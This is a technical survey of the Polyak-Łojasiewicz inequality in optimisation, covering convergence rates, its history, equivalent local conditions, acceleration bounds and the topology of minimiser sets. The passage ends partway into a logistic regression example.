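Strong convexity implies PL with the same μ. A μ-strongly convex f satisfies f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + ½μ‖y − x‖² for every y. The right-hand side is smallest at y = x − ∇f(x)/μ, where it equals f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). So f* is at least this value, which rearranges to PL. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves the same result by completing the square. Near a nondegenerate minimum, the Hessian eigenvalues are at least λ_min − ε, so PL holds there with μ = λ_min − ε and recovers the exponent 2(λ_min − ε) for the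 loss.

### The flow has finite length

A falling loss does not show where x(t) goes, since the point could in principle drift along a valley forever. PL excludes this too. Rearranged, it reads ‖∇f‖ ≥ √(2μ(f − f*)), and so

d/dt √(f − f*) = −‖∇f‖² / (2√(f − f*)) ≤ −√(μ/2)·‖∇f‖

The speed of the flow is ‖∇f‖. Integrating over all time bounds the length of the whole path:

length ≤ √(2(f(x(0)) − f*)/μ)

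On the parabola ½μx² the right-hand side equals |x(0)|, the exact distance to the minimum, so no smaller constant would do.

A path of finite length must settle at a single point x_∞. The loss there is f*, so a PL function always attains its infimum. Applying the length bound from time t onwards gives the speed of approach:

‖x(t) − x_∞‖ ≤ e^(−μt)·√(2(f(x(0)) − f*)/μ)

The exponent is half that of the loss, as near a nondegenerate minimum, but x_∞ now depends on the start.

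The inequality need not hold everywhere. Let R be the length bound, and suppose that PL holds only in the closed ball of radius R around x(0), with f* still the infimum over the whole space. While the flow is in the ball, it has travelled at most

√(2/μ)·(√(f(x(0)) − f*) − √(f(x(t)) − f*))

which is less than R as long as the loss is above f*. When the gradient is Lipschitz, a flow that starts at a non-critical point never reaches a critical point in finite time, so it never reaches the edge of the ball. It converges to a global minimiser inside the ball at the full rate. *Local Conditions for Global Convergence of Gradient Flows and Proximal Point Sequences* (2023) describes a theorem of this form and studies such conditions in general metric spaces.

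The two-parameter model with loss f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² shows the ball at work. Its gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a), so

½‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)·f

For the loss L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)², the ratio ½‖∇L‖²/L equals a² + b², the squared distance from the origin. PL fails globally because the origin is a saddle point with loss ½. The point (2, 1) also has loss ½, but it is 2.236 from the origin. Every point within 0.618 of it is at least 1.618 from the origin, so PL holds in that ball with μ = 2.618. The bound on the path length is then √(1/2.618) = 0.618, which equals the radius of the ball. The flow from (2, 1) therefore stays in the ball, and the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−5.2t). The actual path is shorter than the bound. The flow keeps a² − b² constant, so it ends near (1.82, 0.55), which is 0.49 from the start.

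For L-smooth f, the initial gap is at most ½L times the squared distance to the nearest minimiser, so the length bound becomes √κ times that distance. *Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019) studies how far this factor can be reduced. On quadratics the path is at most 1 + 2.5√(log κ) times the distance. For PL functions in high dimension, the paper gives an example whose factor grows like κ^(1/4), up to a logarithm. The example is a sum of identical one-dimensional functions, each with a stretch where the slope is small. The starting coordinates are staggered so that they fall to zero one after another, and the path follows the edges of a cube instead of its diagonal. The worst-case factor for PL functions therefore lies between κ^(1/4), up to a logarithm, and √κ.

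### Gradient descent

The discrete proof replaces the energy identity with a bound on a single step. L-smoothness implies

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + ½L‖y − x‖²

Substituting the step y = x_k − ∇f(x_k)/L gives f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − ‖∇f(x_k)‖²/(2L). By PL, the decrease is at least (μ/L)(f(x_k) − f*), and therefore

f(x_k) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)^k (f(x_0) − f*)

For any step size η up to 1/L, the factor is 1 − μη. The path-length argument also carries over, with a bound twice as large, so the iterates converge to a single minimiser.

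The factor 1 − μ/L is larger than necessary. For κ = 100 it is 0.99, and cutting the loss a millionfold takes up to 1,375 steps, while the flow needs only the time equivalent of 691 steps. The smoothness bound cancels half of the first-order decrease because it allows for the largest possible upward curvature at every step. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2022) prove a smaller factor in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization*. They treat the worst ratio of successive gaps as an optimisation problem, relax it to a semidefinite program (an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues) and bound it through the dual problem. For η = 1/L their factor is (2L − 2μ)/(2L + μ), or 0.985 in the example, and 919 steps suffice.

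### From 1963 to the paper that named the condition

Three authors published versions of the condition in 1963. Boris Polyak, writing in Russian, showed that gradient descent converges linearly under the condition and that the iterates themselves converge linearly to a particular solution. Stanisław Łojasiewicz, writing in French, proved that every real-analytic function satisfies such an inequality near each critical point, possibly with a different exponent. T. Leżański, writing in German, used a condition of this kind for gradient methods in Banach spaces, which can be infinite-dimensional.

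Machine-learning researchers took up the condition half a century later. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) gave it its present name in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*. They had been looking for the assumption that makes the linear rate for least squares easiest to prove, and found that PL is weaker than the other conditions then in use for linear convergence to a global minimum. In *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), a retrospective written after the 2016 paper won a Test of Time award, they recall that they first called the condition "strong invexity" (a smooth function is invex if all its critical points are global minimisers), but another condition already had that name.

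According to the retrospective, the optimisation researcher Ruoyu Sun doubted in 2015 that PL was new in substance, since it seemed to cover the same functions as the error bound of Luo and Tseng (1993), ‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c·dist(x, minimisers). He was right, since the two conditions are equivalent up to constants for L-smooth functions. PL adds the short proof, which never refers to the nearest minimiser.

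Other objections concerned errors. The first draft overstated the range of problems with a non-smooth term to which the method extends, and this contributed to the paper's rejection by the conference AISTATS. The analysis of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, had assumptions that cannot hold together on the whole space. It bounded the average squared size of the estimates, while PL forces the gradient to grow without limit whenever the loss does. The 2026 version bounds only the variance σ² of the estimates. With a constant step η ≤ 1/L the expected gap after k steps is then at most

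(1 − μη)^k (f(x_0) − f*) + ηLσ²/(2μ)

so the method converges linearly down to a noise level that shrinks in proportion to η.

### Least squares and the size of μ

Linear least squares has the loss f(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖². If the matrix A has more columns than rows, or linearly dependent columns, then the Hessian H = AᵀA is singular and the minimisers fill a line, a plane or a larger flat set. Let x̂ be the minimiser nearest to x. Then ∇f(x) = H(x − x̂) and f(x) − f* = ½(x − x̂)ᵀH(x − x̂). Writing u_i for the components of x − x̂ along the eigenvectors of H, the two sides of PL become

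½ Σ λ_i² u_i²  and  μ·½ Σ λ_i u_i²

Zero eigenvalues contribute nothing to either side of the inequality, so it holds with μ equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of H. No larger μ works, because equality holds along the corresponding eigenvector.

With two identical features, for example, the loss might be ½(x₁ + x₂ − 2)². Its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so μ = 2, and the loss decays like e^(−4t) although it is not strongly convex. The flow from (3, 1) goes straight to (2, 0). In general, the flow on least squares ends at the minimiser nearest to its start, as Gupta and colleagues' closed-form solution confirms.

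Francis Bach, a machine learning optimisation researcher, objected in 2015 that μ can be so small that the linear rate is worse than the sublinear rate for convex functions over any realistic number of iterations. If L = 1, μ = 10^-6 and the flow starts at distance 1 from the nearest minimiser, the PL bound can be as large as ½e^(−2μt), which drops below the convex bound 1/(4t) only after t ≈ 8.3 million.

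For convex problems, Bach's point holds, and the remedy is to use whichever bound is smaller. The 1/t bound is generally not available without convexity.

A tiny μ also doesn't always mean a slow flow. For ½(x² + δy²), the PL constant is 1 when δ = 0 and drops to 10^-9 when δ = 10^-9, but the flow barely changes. From (1, 1), the loss still falls like ½e^(−2t) until it reaches about 5 × 10^-10, and then the remainder decays slowly. The PL constant depends on the worst point in the region, even when that point matters little for the accuracy someone needs.

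### A nonconvex example, and why PL is hard to check

The standard nonconvex example is

f(x) = x² + 3sin²x

with f'(x) = 2x + 3sin 2x and f''(x) = 2 + 6cos 2x. The second derivative ranges from −4 to 8, so f is L-smooth with L = 8 and is not convex. The slope vanishes only at x = 0. In 2016 Karimi and colleagues gave the constant μ = 1/32, which is valid but loose. The ratio ½f'(x)²/f(x) is smallest near x = ±2.2, where the slope is only 1.55 at a height of 6.8, and its value there is about 0.175.

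Around the minimum, this function's second derivative is positive only for |x| < 0.955, so an argument from positive curvature covers only that interval. PL holds on the whole line, but it gives a loose bound on the rate. Near zero the loss decays like e^(−16t), while PL guarantees only e^(−0.35t). A flow from x = 3 reaches x = 1 at t ≈ 0.78, but the PL bound guarantees a loss that low only by t ≈ 3.0.

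A strongly convex function stays strongly convex when any convex function is added to it, so people can prove strong convexity of a complicated objective by checking its terms separately. This does not work for PL. Adding the parabola (x − π)² to the example gives a function with derivative 4x − 2π + 3 sin 2x, which is zero at π/2, and its second derivative there is 4 − 6 = −2. The sum has a local maximum between two minima, so it is not PL, even though the example is PL and the parabola is strongly convex. A training loss is a sum over training examples, so proving PL for each example's loss is not enough, and the proof must also account for how the examples interact.

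PL is also hard to verify because the inequality contains f*, which is usually unknown. If the loss is never negative, then f − f* ≤ f, so the computable ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f) is a lower bound on the true ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2(f − f*)). The proof of the rate uses PL only at points the flow visits, so measuring the computable ratio along a run certifies the decay over the part already completed, but not beyond it. Guaranteeing the rate in advance requires a lower bound derived from the structure of the problem. For some networks with squared-error loss, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel gives such a bound.

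### The converse, and bounds with a prefactor

PL is also necessary for this kind of decay. Suppose that every starting point x(0) has

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ e^(−2μt)(f(x(0)) − f*) for all t ≥ 0

The two sides of the decay bound are equal at t = 0. The left side can stay at or below the right only if its derivative at t = 0 is no larger than the right side's, so −‖∇f(x(0))‖² ≤ −2μ(f(x(0)) − f*). This is PL at x(0), with the same μ. Any condition that guarantees this decay from every starting point therefore implies PL.

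Abbaszadehpeivasti and colleagues prove the discrete counterpart. Suppose a gradient descent step of size 1/L multiplies the gap f − f* by at most γ < 1 from every point whose loss is no higher than at the start. By L-smoothness, one such step lowers f by at most 3‖∇f‖²/(2L), so (1 − γ)(f − f*) ≤ 3‖∇f‖²/(2L), and PL holds at those points with constant L(1 − γ)/3. The constants no longer match exactly, because PL with constant μ gives γ = 1 − μ/L, and substituting this γ recovers PL only with constant μ/3.

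Many convergence theorems have a weaker form, with a prefactor A > 1:

f(x(t)) − f* ≤ A·e^(−ct)(f(x(0)) − f*)

The two sides are no longer equal at t = 0, so differentiation gives nothing. To see what the prefactor permits, write m(t) for the ratio ½‖∇f‖²/(f − f*) at x(t). The energy identity then gives the gap exactly:

f(x(t)) − f* = (f(x(0)) − f*)·exp(−2∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

PL requires m ≥ μ at every moment, whereas a bound with a prefactor constrains only the integral of m and so allows brief periods of slow convergence.

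Such a patch can make the PL constant tiny while adding little to the time the flow takes. In one dimension, suppose that where the loss is 1 above its minimum, the slope falls from 1 to 10^-6 and rises back to 1, changing by 10 per unit of distance. The PL constant is then at most 5 × 10^-13. The flow crosses this dip in slope in about (2/10)·log(10^6) ≈ 2.8 units of time, because it speeds up exponentially once it is past the lowest slope.

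For L-smooth, twice differentiable f, some form of PL nevertheless survives. By the time T = log(2A)/c the gap has at least halved, so the integral of ‖∇f‖² up to T is at least half the initial gap. Along the flow the gradient grows by a factor of at most e^(Lt), since no Hessian eigenvalue is below −L. Combining the two gives PL with the constant

μ' = L / (2((2A)^(2L/c) − 1))

For A = 2 and c = L this is L/30. For c = L/10 it is about 5 × 10^-13·L, and the dip shows that constants this small can occur. The bound on the path length is much less sensitive to c. The speed is at most √(2L(f − f*)), so the path is no longer than (2/c)√(2AL(f(x(0)) − f*)), and the flow still converges to one point at rate c/2.

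Accepting a prefactor can improve the rate. Hermant (2026), in *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition*, studies PL functions with a unique minimiser x* that also satisfy

⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≥ a‖∇f(x)‖‖x − x*‖

for some a between 0 and 1. This aiming condition sets a minimum, a, for the cosine of the angle between the downhill direction and the direction to x*. Suppose also that f − f* lies between ½μ₀‖x − x*‖² and ½L₀‖x − x*‖². Hermant proves that the gap under gradient flow is at most 1 + √(L₀/μ₀) times its initial value times e^(−a√(μμ₀)t).

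For x² + 3sin²x the constants are a = 1, μ₀ = 2 and L₀ = 8, so the bound is 3e^(−0.59t), compared with e^(−0.35t) from PL alone. The first bound is tighter after t ≈ 4.6. Its faster rate comes from μ₀, which a nearly flat region of the function affects much less than it affects μ.

### Acceleration needs more than PL

For strongly convex functions, Yurii Nesterov's accelerated method converges faster than gradient descent and also uses only gradients. Each iteration first extrapolates along the previous displacement, to y_k = x_k + β(x_k − x_{k−1}), and then takes a gradient step from y_k. The method reaches accuracy ε in a number of steps of order √κ·log(1/ε), compared with κ·log(1/ε) for gradient descent. For κ = 10,000, that is roughly a hundredfold fewer steps.

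PL cannot replace strong convexity in the proofs for every algorithm, although Karimi and colleagues believed in 2016 that it could. *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz Functions* (Yue, Fang and Lin, 2022) proves that for every method that uses only loss values and gradients, there are L-smooth PL functions on which it needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) gradient evaluations. Gradient descent is therefore optimal for this class up to a constant factor. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds under α-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Conditions* (2026) extends the result to the weaker inequalities f − f* ≤ τ‖∇f‖^α with 1 ≤ α < 2, for which gradient descent converges sublinearly and no deterministic first-order method achieves a better order.

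The lower bound concerns whole runs from distant starting points. Close to the minimisers, additional smoothness restores the faster rate. Kassing and Weissmann proved this in 2024 for the heavy ball method on functions with four continuous derivatives that satisfy PL near a minimum. They recover the same local factor as for strongly convex functions. Feng and Yuan (2026), in *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C^2 functions*, need only two continuous derivatives and obtain for Nesterov's method the factor

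1 − 2√μ/√(3L + μ)

up to an arbitrarily small ε. For κ = 100 this is 0.885, and about 113 steps shrink the distance a millionfold, compared with 690 for gradient descent and 69 for the heavy ball method at their best settings.

Both proofs use the fact that the minimisers of a twice continuously differentiable PL function locally form a smooth surface. Across the surface the function behaves like a strongly convex one, so momentum helps in the usual way. Along the surface there is almost no force, and friction stops the motion. Feng and Yuan first prove that the method converges at some linear rate, then use this to control how far the linear approximation can drift, so they need no higher derivatives. These theorems apply only once the iterates are in a sufficiently small neighbourhood, and they do not bound the time needed to get there.

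Hermant's aiming condition applies from any start. With suitable, partly random parameters, Nesterov's method then has with high probability a rate of about a(μ₀/L₀)^(1/4)·√(μ/L) per step, against μ/L for gradient descent. It is faster when

a ≥ (L₀/μ₀)^(1/4)·√(μ/L)

If L/μ = 10,000 and L₀/μ₀ = 16, the threshold is a = 0.02, so the downhill direction may be almost 89 degrees away from the direction to the minimum.

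Hermant also corrects an earlier belief that strong quasar-convexity, a condition between strong convexity and PL, is enough for the same acceleration as strong convexity. The hard function of Yue and colleagues is itself strongly quasar-convex. The aiming theorem takes the worst angle and the worst slope from different points, which weakens it. On a strongly convex quadratic, a can be as low as 2√κ/(κ + 1), which falls below the threshold once κ exceeds about 11.4, although Nesterov's method does accelerate on such functions. Hermant therefore also proves a version for gradient flow and for the continuous-time limit of Nesterov's method that requires the aiming condition only on average along the path.

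## What the inequality says about the shape of a function

Near a nondegenerate minimum, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian determines how fast gradient flow converges. Under the PL inequality, the rate depends on the constant μ instead, and the minimisers may form a curve or a surface. The two results are connected because PL restricts the eigenvalues the Hessian can have at a minimiser.

### Every eigenvalue is zero or at least μ

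Let f be twice continuously differentiable (C² for short) and satisfy PL with constant μ in some neighbourhood of a minimiser x̄. Take a unit eigenvector v of the Hessian at x̄, with eigenvalue λ. Since x̄ is a minimum, λ ≥ 0. A short move along v gives

f(x̄ + tv) − f* = ½λt² + terms much smaller than t²

∇f(x̄ + tv) = λtv + terms much smaller than t

Substituting both into PL, dividing by ½t² and letting t shrink to zero leaves

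λ² ≥ μλ

so λ is either zero or at least μ. Rebjock and Boumal build most of their theory on this gap. The smallest positive eigenvalue, written λ₊ from here on, takes over the role that λ_min plays at a nondegenerate minimum.

For linear least squares, the best μ equals λ₊. For the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)², the Hessian eigenvalues at a point (a, b) on the hyperbola ab = 1 are 0 and a² + b², so λ₊ matches the PL ratio found earlier. On a larger region, μ can be far below λ₊ because PL must also hold far from the minimiser, as with x² + 3sin²x on the whole line.

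A gap between the zero and nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian at a minimum does not imply PL. The function f = ½x² + y⁴ has eigenvalues 1 and 0 at the origin, but on the y-axis ½‖∇f‖² = 8y⁶ and f = y⁴, so their ratio, 8y², tends to zero as y → 0. The Hessian is flat in the y direction, but the origin is the only minimiser. PL requires the flat directions of the Hessian to match the directions in which the set of minimisers extends.

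### Four equivalent local properties

Write S for the set of minimisers near x̄ and dist(x, S) for the distance from x to the nearest of them. The error bound of Luo and Tseng compares the slope with that distance:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ μ·dist(x, S)

Quadratic growth puts the same kind of requirement on the loss:

f(x) − f* ≥ ½μ·dist(x, S)²

The Morse–Bott property holds at x̄ if S is a smooth curve or surface near x̄ (a single point counts, as a surface of dimension zero) and the Hessian at x̄ has eigenvalue zero in exactly the directions tangent to S. The tangent directions always have eigenvalue zero, because the gradient vanishes all along S, so the added requirement is that the Hessian is positive definite in the directions perpendicular to S. The constant μ is a lower bound on the positive eigenvalues.

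Rebjock and Boumal prove that for C² functions, PL, the error bound, quadratic growth and Morse–Bott all imply one another near x̄. Passing from one condition to another may only shrink the neighbourhood and replace the constant μ with some μ' < μ, which can be chosen as close to μ as desired.

Under PL, the length bound gives dist(x, S) ≤ √(2(f(x) − f*)/μ), and squaring this yields quadratic growth with the same μ.

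Quadratic growth implies the error bound through the Hessian. If we move a distance t from a minimiser y, perpendicular to S, the distance to S is t up to a smaller error. The loss therefore rises by at least about ½μt², so the curvature in that direction is at least μ. For any x near x̄ with nearest minimiser y, the vector u = x − y is perpendicular to S. To first order, ∇f(x) is ∇²f(y)u, whose length is at least μ‖u‖. The correction is much smaller than ‖u‖, so the error bound holds with a constant slightly smaller than μ.

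The error bound implies PL by a similar expansion. Up to smaller errors, the gap f(x) − f* equals ½⟨u, ∇²f(y)u⟩, which is at most ½‖u‖‖∇f(x)‖. The error bound gives ‖u‖ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖/μ, so f(x) − f* ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ), again with a slight loss in the constant.

Morse–Bott implies quadratic growth directly from the Taylor expansion. Proving that PL implies Morse–Bott is harder, because PL does not assume that the minimisers form a surface. Let n be the dimension of the space, let d be the number of positive eigenvalues of the Hessian at x̄, and let P be the projection onto the span of their eigenvectors. The equation P∇f(x) = 0 is a system of d equations whose derivatives at x̄ are linearly independent, so by the implicit function theorem its solutions near x̄ form a smooth surface Z of dimension n − d. Every minimiser near x̄ lies on Z.

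It remains to show that every point of Z near x̄ is a minimiser. The Hessian is continuous, so the eigenvalues that are zero at x̄ are still close to zero at a nearby minimiser y. No eigenvalue at y can lie strictly between 0 and μ, so these are exactly zero, and the Hessian at y also has d positive eigenvalues, with nearly the same eigenvectors. At a point y + u near S, the gradient is approximately ∇²f(y)u, so it lies almost entirely in the directions that P keeps. On Z the component of the gradient in those directions is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, and by PL the point is a minimiser. Hence S and Z coincide near x̄.

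Going from Morse–Bott to PL can require a slightly smaller constant. For example, f(x) = ½x² − x³/6 has second derivative 1 at its minimum, so Morse–Bott holds with μ = 1. But the ratio ½f'(x)²/f(x) is below 1 for every small positive x, and is about 0.993 at x = 0.01. PL with μ = 1 therefore fails in every neighbourhood of the minimum, while PL with any smaller constant holds close enough to the minimum.

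The equivalence lets us combine the two earlier convergence theorems. Suppose Morse–Bott holds at x̄, and let λ₊ be the smallest positive eigenvalue of the Hessian there. For every 0 < ε < λ₊, PL holds near x̄ with constant λ₊ − ε, and if a flow starts close enough to x̄, its path is too short to leave that neighbourhood. The flow then converges to a minimiser. Up to constant factors, its loss decays at least as fast as e^(−2(λ₊−ε)t), and its distance to that minimiser decays at least as fast as e^(−(λ₊−ε)t). When x̄ is nondegenerate, λ₊ is λ_min.

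The long-run decay rate depends more on the smallest positive eigenvalue at the end of the path than on the one at the minimiser nearest the start. The flow on ½(ab − 1)² from (2, 1) ends near (1.82, 0.55), where λ₊ = √13 ≈ 3.61, so its loss eventually decays like e^(−7.2t). This is faster than the e^(−5.2t) that PL guarantees on the ball around the starting point.

People can also check whichever property is easiest. In matrix factorisation, for example, the variables are two thin matrices A and B with r columns each, and the loss is g(ABᵀ) for some function g. Replacing A by AJ and B by B(Jᵀ)⁻¹, for any invertible J, leaves the product and the loss unchanged, so the minimisers are never isolated. Rebjock and Boumal explain that Morse–Bott still holds at minimisers whose product has the full rank r, if the second derivative of g is positive definite among matrices of that rank. PL near those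 minimisers then follows without further calculation.

### A cross, and why two derivatives matter

The step from PL to a smooth surface fails for functions with only one continuous derivative. Rebjock and Boumal's counterexample, which Christopher Criscitiello found, is

f(x, y) = x²y²/(x² + y²), with f(0, 0) = 0

Its minimisers are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin, so near that point they do not form a smooth curve. The gradient is continuous, and

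½‖∇f‖²/f = 2(x⁶ + y⁶)/(x² + y²)³

This ratio approaches 2 near the axes and is smallest on the diagonals, where it equals ½. PL therefore holds on the whole plane with μ = ½, and gradient flow converges exponentially from every starting point. On the diagonal x = y, both coordinates decay like e^(−t/2) and the loss decays like e^(−t), which is the rate PL guarantees.

At any point of the x-axis other than the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along y and 0 along x, and on the y-axis the directions swap. The Hessian therefore has different limits along the two axes, so it is not continuous at the origin. For the same reason, no C² function can have a cross of minimisers and satisfy PL near it. Since the gradient vanishes along both lines, the Hessian would have to be zero at the crossing, yet it would have an eigenvalue of at least μ at every other point of the cross.

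The polynomial f = ½x²y² has the same minimisers and is smooth, so PL must fail for it at the origin, where the two axes cross. The ratio ‖∇f‖²/(2f) equals x² + y², which tends to zero there. On the diagonal x = y, the flow obeys dx/dt = −x³, and the distance to the minimisers shrinks only like 1/√t.

Twice differentiability also matters for the constants and the other implications. The cross function satisfies the error bound with constant 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 but PL only with constant ½, however small the neighbourhood. When the gradient is merely L-Lipschitz, the error bound with constant μ guarantees PL in general only with constant μ²/L. Quadratic growth can hold without PL. For example, 2x² + x²sin(1/√|x|) is at least x² everywhere, but it has local minima with positive values at points arbitrarily close to x = 0, and gradient flow can get stuck at any of them.

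### A circle of minimisers

In the plane, take

f(x) = ¼(‖x‖² − 1)²

Its minimisers are the points of the unit circle. The gradient is (‖x‖² − 1)x, so with r = ‖x‖,

½‖∇f‖² = ½r²(r² − 1)² = 2r²·f

At distance r from the origin, the Hessian has eigenvalues 3r² − 1 in the radial direction and r² − 1 in the tangential direction. On the unit circle these are 2 and 0, so Morse–Bott holds with μ = 2. PL holds with constant 2ρ² on the region r ≥ ρ, so the constant is close to 2 on a thin ring around the circle.

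Just inside the circle the tangential eigenvalue r² − 1 is negative. Every neighbourhood of every minimiser contains such points, so f is not convex near any of them. A flow that starts there still converges exponentially, because it never moves in the tangential direction. It travels along the ray through its starting point, and r follows

r(t)² = 1/(1 + Ce^(−2t)), where C = (1 − r(0)²)/r(0)²

The loss eventually decays like e^(−4t), which is e^(−2μt) with μ = 2.

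PL fails at the origin because the gradient is zero there but the loss is ¼. Both Hessian eigenvalues are −1, so the origin is a local maximum. Regions that come close to it have small PL constants, which give loose guarantees. For example, the constant on the region r ≥ 0.1 is 0.02, so PL guarantees a millionfold reduction in the loss only after 345 units of time. Starting from r = 0.1, the flow takes about 5.8.

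No C² function whose set of minimisers is the circle satisfies PL everywhere, so the failure inside the circle is not specific to the formula above.

### The global inequality among its neighbours

The four local properties separate when they have to hold at every point of the space. Karimi and colleagues compared the global conditions in 2016 and revised the comparison in their 2026 retrospective. Their ordering applies to L-smooth functions. It also includes the restricted secant inequality,

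⟨∇f(x), x − x_p⟩ ≥ μ‖x − x_p‖²

where x_p is the minimiser nearest to x. Under this condition the downhill direction always has a component towards the nearest minimiser, so the distance to S shrinks at least like e^(−μt) and never grows.

| Condition at every point | What it requires | A function that satisfies it but not the condition in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity | Hessian eigenvalues at least μ (for C² functions) | |
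| Restricted secant inequality | Downhill direction leads towards the nearest minimiser | x² + 3sin²x |
| PL, or equivalently the error bound | Slope large enough for the height, or for the distance | r²(1 + ½sin(θ − 10 log r)) |
| Quadratic growth | Height large enough for the distance | ½x² − 4x + (3/2)log(x² + 1) + 4arctan x |

Each condition in the table implies those below it, with possibly different constants. The 2016 paper left open whether some of the conditions in the full list are equivalent. The revised version uses counterexamples, found with help from Google's Gemini model, to show that no further equivalences hold for general L-smooth functions. It also adds three conditions, two of which are equivalent to the restricted secant inequality. For convex functions, the restricted secant inequality, PL and quadratic growth are all equivalent. Strong convexity is still stricter,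 as the function ½x² on the plane shows.

The standard nonconvex example x² + 3sin²x also satisfies the restricted secant inequality, as does every PL function in one dimension. A function that satisfies PL but not the restricted secant inequality therefore needs at least two dimensions. Karimi and colleagues call their example the "toilet flush". In polar coordinates it is the third function in the table, and its graph is a bowl with a groove that spirals into the centre. At the point (0.98, −0.20), the inner product of the gradient with x is 2 − √26 ≈ −3.1, so the flow from there initially moves away from the only minimiser.

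PL still holds, with a constant of about 0.01. The flow settles near the bottom of the groove and follows it inwards. Each full turn takes about 62 units of time and multiplies the distance from the centre by about 0.53, so the loss decays like e^(−0.02t). This function is L-smooth but not C², because f/r² keeps oscillating as r shrinks, which rules out a second-order Taylor expansion at the minimum. For C² functions, Rebjock and Boumal show that the restricted secant inequality is a fifth equivalent condition near a minimiser.

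Of the conditions in the table, only quadratic growth fails to guarantee convergence to a global minimum. The function in the last row has derivative x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1), which is zero at x = 2, where the loss is about 0.84. Every flow that starts to the right of 2 converges to 2. The function is infinitely differentiable, so the local theorem applies, but only near its minimum at zero.

Requiring every critical point to be a global minimiser does not fix this, because the slope can still become too small as the distance from the minimum grows. Karimi and colleagues could not settle whether that requirement is enough on a bounded region around the minimisers. With Gemini's help, they produced incorrect proofs both that it is and that it is not.

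### Bounded minimisers are a single point

If a C² function on ℝⁿ satisfies PL everywhere and has a bounded set of minimisers, then it has exactly one minimiser. Ben Nejma (2025) proves this in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal published the theorem earlier in a blog post, with a similar proof.

The proof uses gradient flow to learn about the set S. Let π(x) be the point where the flow from x ends. The length bound makes the remaining path uniformly short after a long time, for all starting points in a bounded region, so π is continuous. It leaves every minimiser where it is. Now take x in S and follow the point

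π((1 − s)x)

as s goes from 0 to 1. It starts at x, ends at π(0) and stays in S throughout. Doing this for all x at once shrinks S continuously to a single point without leaving S, which is what it means for S to be contractible. A line and a plane are contractible, but a circle and a sphere are not.

S is also a smooth surface without an edge, by the local theorem. A standard result of algebraic topology is that a bounded, closed surface of this kind is never contractible if its dimension is one or more. S must therefore have dimension zero, and a contractible set of dimension zero is one point. The Hessian at that point has no zero eigenvalues, by Morse–Bott, so the minimum is nondegenerate and f is strongly convex near it.

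For the circle, the end-point map is π(x) = x/‖x‖, which has no continuous extension to the origin. Any flow that brought the whole disc to its rim while fixing the rim would have a discontinuous end-point map, which PL does not allow. The same argument can rule out PL without a search for critical points. For example, the minimisers of ½(ab − 1)² form two separate branches, so their set is not contractible and the loss cannot satisfy PL globally.

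Both assumptions are necessary. Half the squared distance to the interval [0, 1] satisfies PL with μ = 1 and has a bounded set of minimisers, but its second derivative jumps at 0 and 1. The function (y − g(x))² is as smooth as g and satisfies PL with μ = 2, but its minimisers form the graph of g, which is unbounded. Ben Nejma also uses the PL framework to recover Edgar Asplund's 1969 theorem that the squared distance to a closed set is C² everywhere only when the set is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set.

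### Smooth global PL functions are nonlinear least squares

For functions with derivatives of every order, Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock (2026), in *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares*, describe the whole class, including functions with unbounded sets of minimisers. Every such function on ℝⁿ that satisfies PL globally has the form

f(x) = f* + ‖φ(x)‖²

where φ maps ℝⁿ to ℝᵏ, k is n minus the dimension of S, and the matrix of derivatives of φ has rank k at every point. Minimising f therefore amounts to solving the k equations φ(x) = 0, a nonlinear least-squares problem.

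The converse requires a uniform bound. If f(x) = ½‖F(x) − b‖² and the smallest singular value of the k × n derivative matrix of F is at least σ > 0 everywhere, then f satisfies PL with μ = σ². Rank k at every point is not enough, because the smallest singular value could approach zero far away.

The proof divides the space into sets of points that flow to the same minimiser. Each set is a smoothly bent copy of ℝᵏ on which f has a single, nondegenerate minimum. Boumal and colleagues first deform the space near the minimum so that all the Hessian's eigenvalues there are equal. Without this step, almost all trajectories would arrive along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, so their directions of arrival would not distinguish them. After the deformation, trajectories arrive from every direction, and each point gets a new position determined by its loss and the direction from which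 its trajectory reaches the minimiser. Finally, they match neighbouring sets by moving points sideways at constant loss.

The minimisers of a global PL function can thus form a line or a plane, possibly a curved one, but never a circle, a sphere or a cylinder. Nor can they form a knotted line in three-dimensional space. When S is a smoothly bent copy of ℝᵐ, which is always true in dimension two or lower, a smooth change of coordinates turns f into

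f* + y²_{m+1} + … + y²_n

When S has dimension three or more, it need not be homeomorphic to a Euclidean space. In 1935 J. H. C. Whitehead constructed a contractible three-dimensional space that is not homeomorphic to ℝ³, and Boumal and colleagues show that it is the set of minimisers of some smooth global PL function on ℝ⁴. No change of coordinates turns that function into a quadratic, but one exists if we add a variable on which the function does not depend.

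### Weakening the global inequality

Global PL forces the slope to grow without limit as the loss does, which excludes some ordinary problems. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, gives a logistic regression example with two data points that pull a single parameter k in opposite directions. Its loss is

log(1 + eᵏ) + log(1 + e^(−2k))

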